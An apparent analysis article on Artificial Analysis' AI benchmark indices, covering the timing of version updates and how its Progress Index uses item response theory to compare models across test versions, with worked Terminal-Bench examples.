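Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It then released version 4.2 three days after announcing results for Fable 5.1. The tests it added included AA-Briefcase, for which it had been publishing results since June. The company therefore already had scores for many of the leading models when it made the test 15% of the index.

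This is a reasonable worry about a company that helps labs evaluate models before launch, but the results don't suggest that it favored Anthropic. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra under version 4.2, tied with it under 4.3 and fell 8 points behind under version 5. A fixed update schedule would still make it easier to trust that the company doesn't time updates around particular results.

### One scale over time

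Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index with version 5 in October to make models from different years comparable. It estimates the index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams, as long as some students took more than one.

In its common form, the method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and it predicts the score from the difference:

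Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718, and s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

For example, if s is 1 for both versions of Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's score of 89% on version 2.1 means that its ability is 2.09 units above that version's difficulty. Its score of 49% on version 4.0 puts its ability 0.04 units below that version's difficulty, so version 4.0 is about 2.13 units harder.

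GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on version 4.0, which puts its ability about 0.41 units above Opus 5's. The formula predicts that Astra would score about 92% on version 2.1. The 10-point gap between the two models on version 4.0 would shrink to only 3 points on version 2.1, another sign that the older version is saturated.

The same calculation can also be wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 39.9% on version 4.0, it predicts about 85% on version 2.1. But in July, Sol had scored slightly above Opus 5's 89% on that version, at a slightly lower effort setting. A single ability number can't describe a model that is strong on one set of tasks and weaker on another. Using many tests reduces this error but also hides such differences.

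Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for its charts of improvement over time, including the comparisons between countries and between open-weights and proprietary models. It still uses the Intelligence Index to rank current models.

Some outside users have switched to a different scale. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 rescored only the newest models. It now uses Epoch AI's index, which also relies on item response theory. That index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in, and older ones can shift by a few points.

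The Progress Index measures general capability, and Artificial Analysis lists no equivalent for individual industries. A law firm therefore can't compare Fable 5.2's 63 points with Fable 5's July score to measure how much better the newer model is at legal work. Artificial Analysis would have to run Fable 5 on the current tests to measure that.
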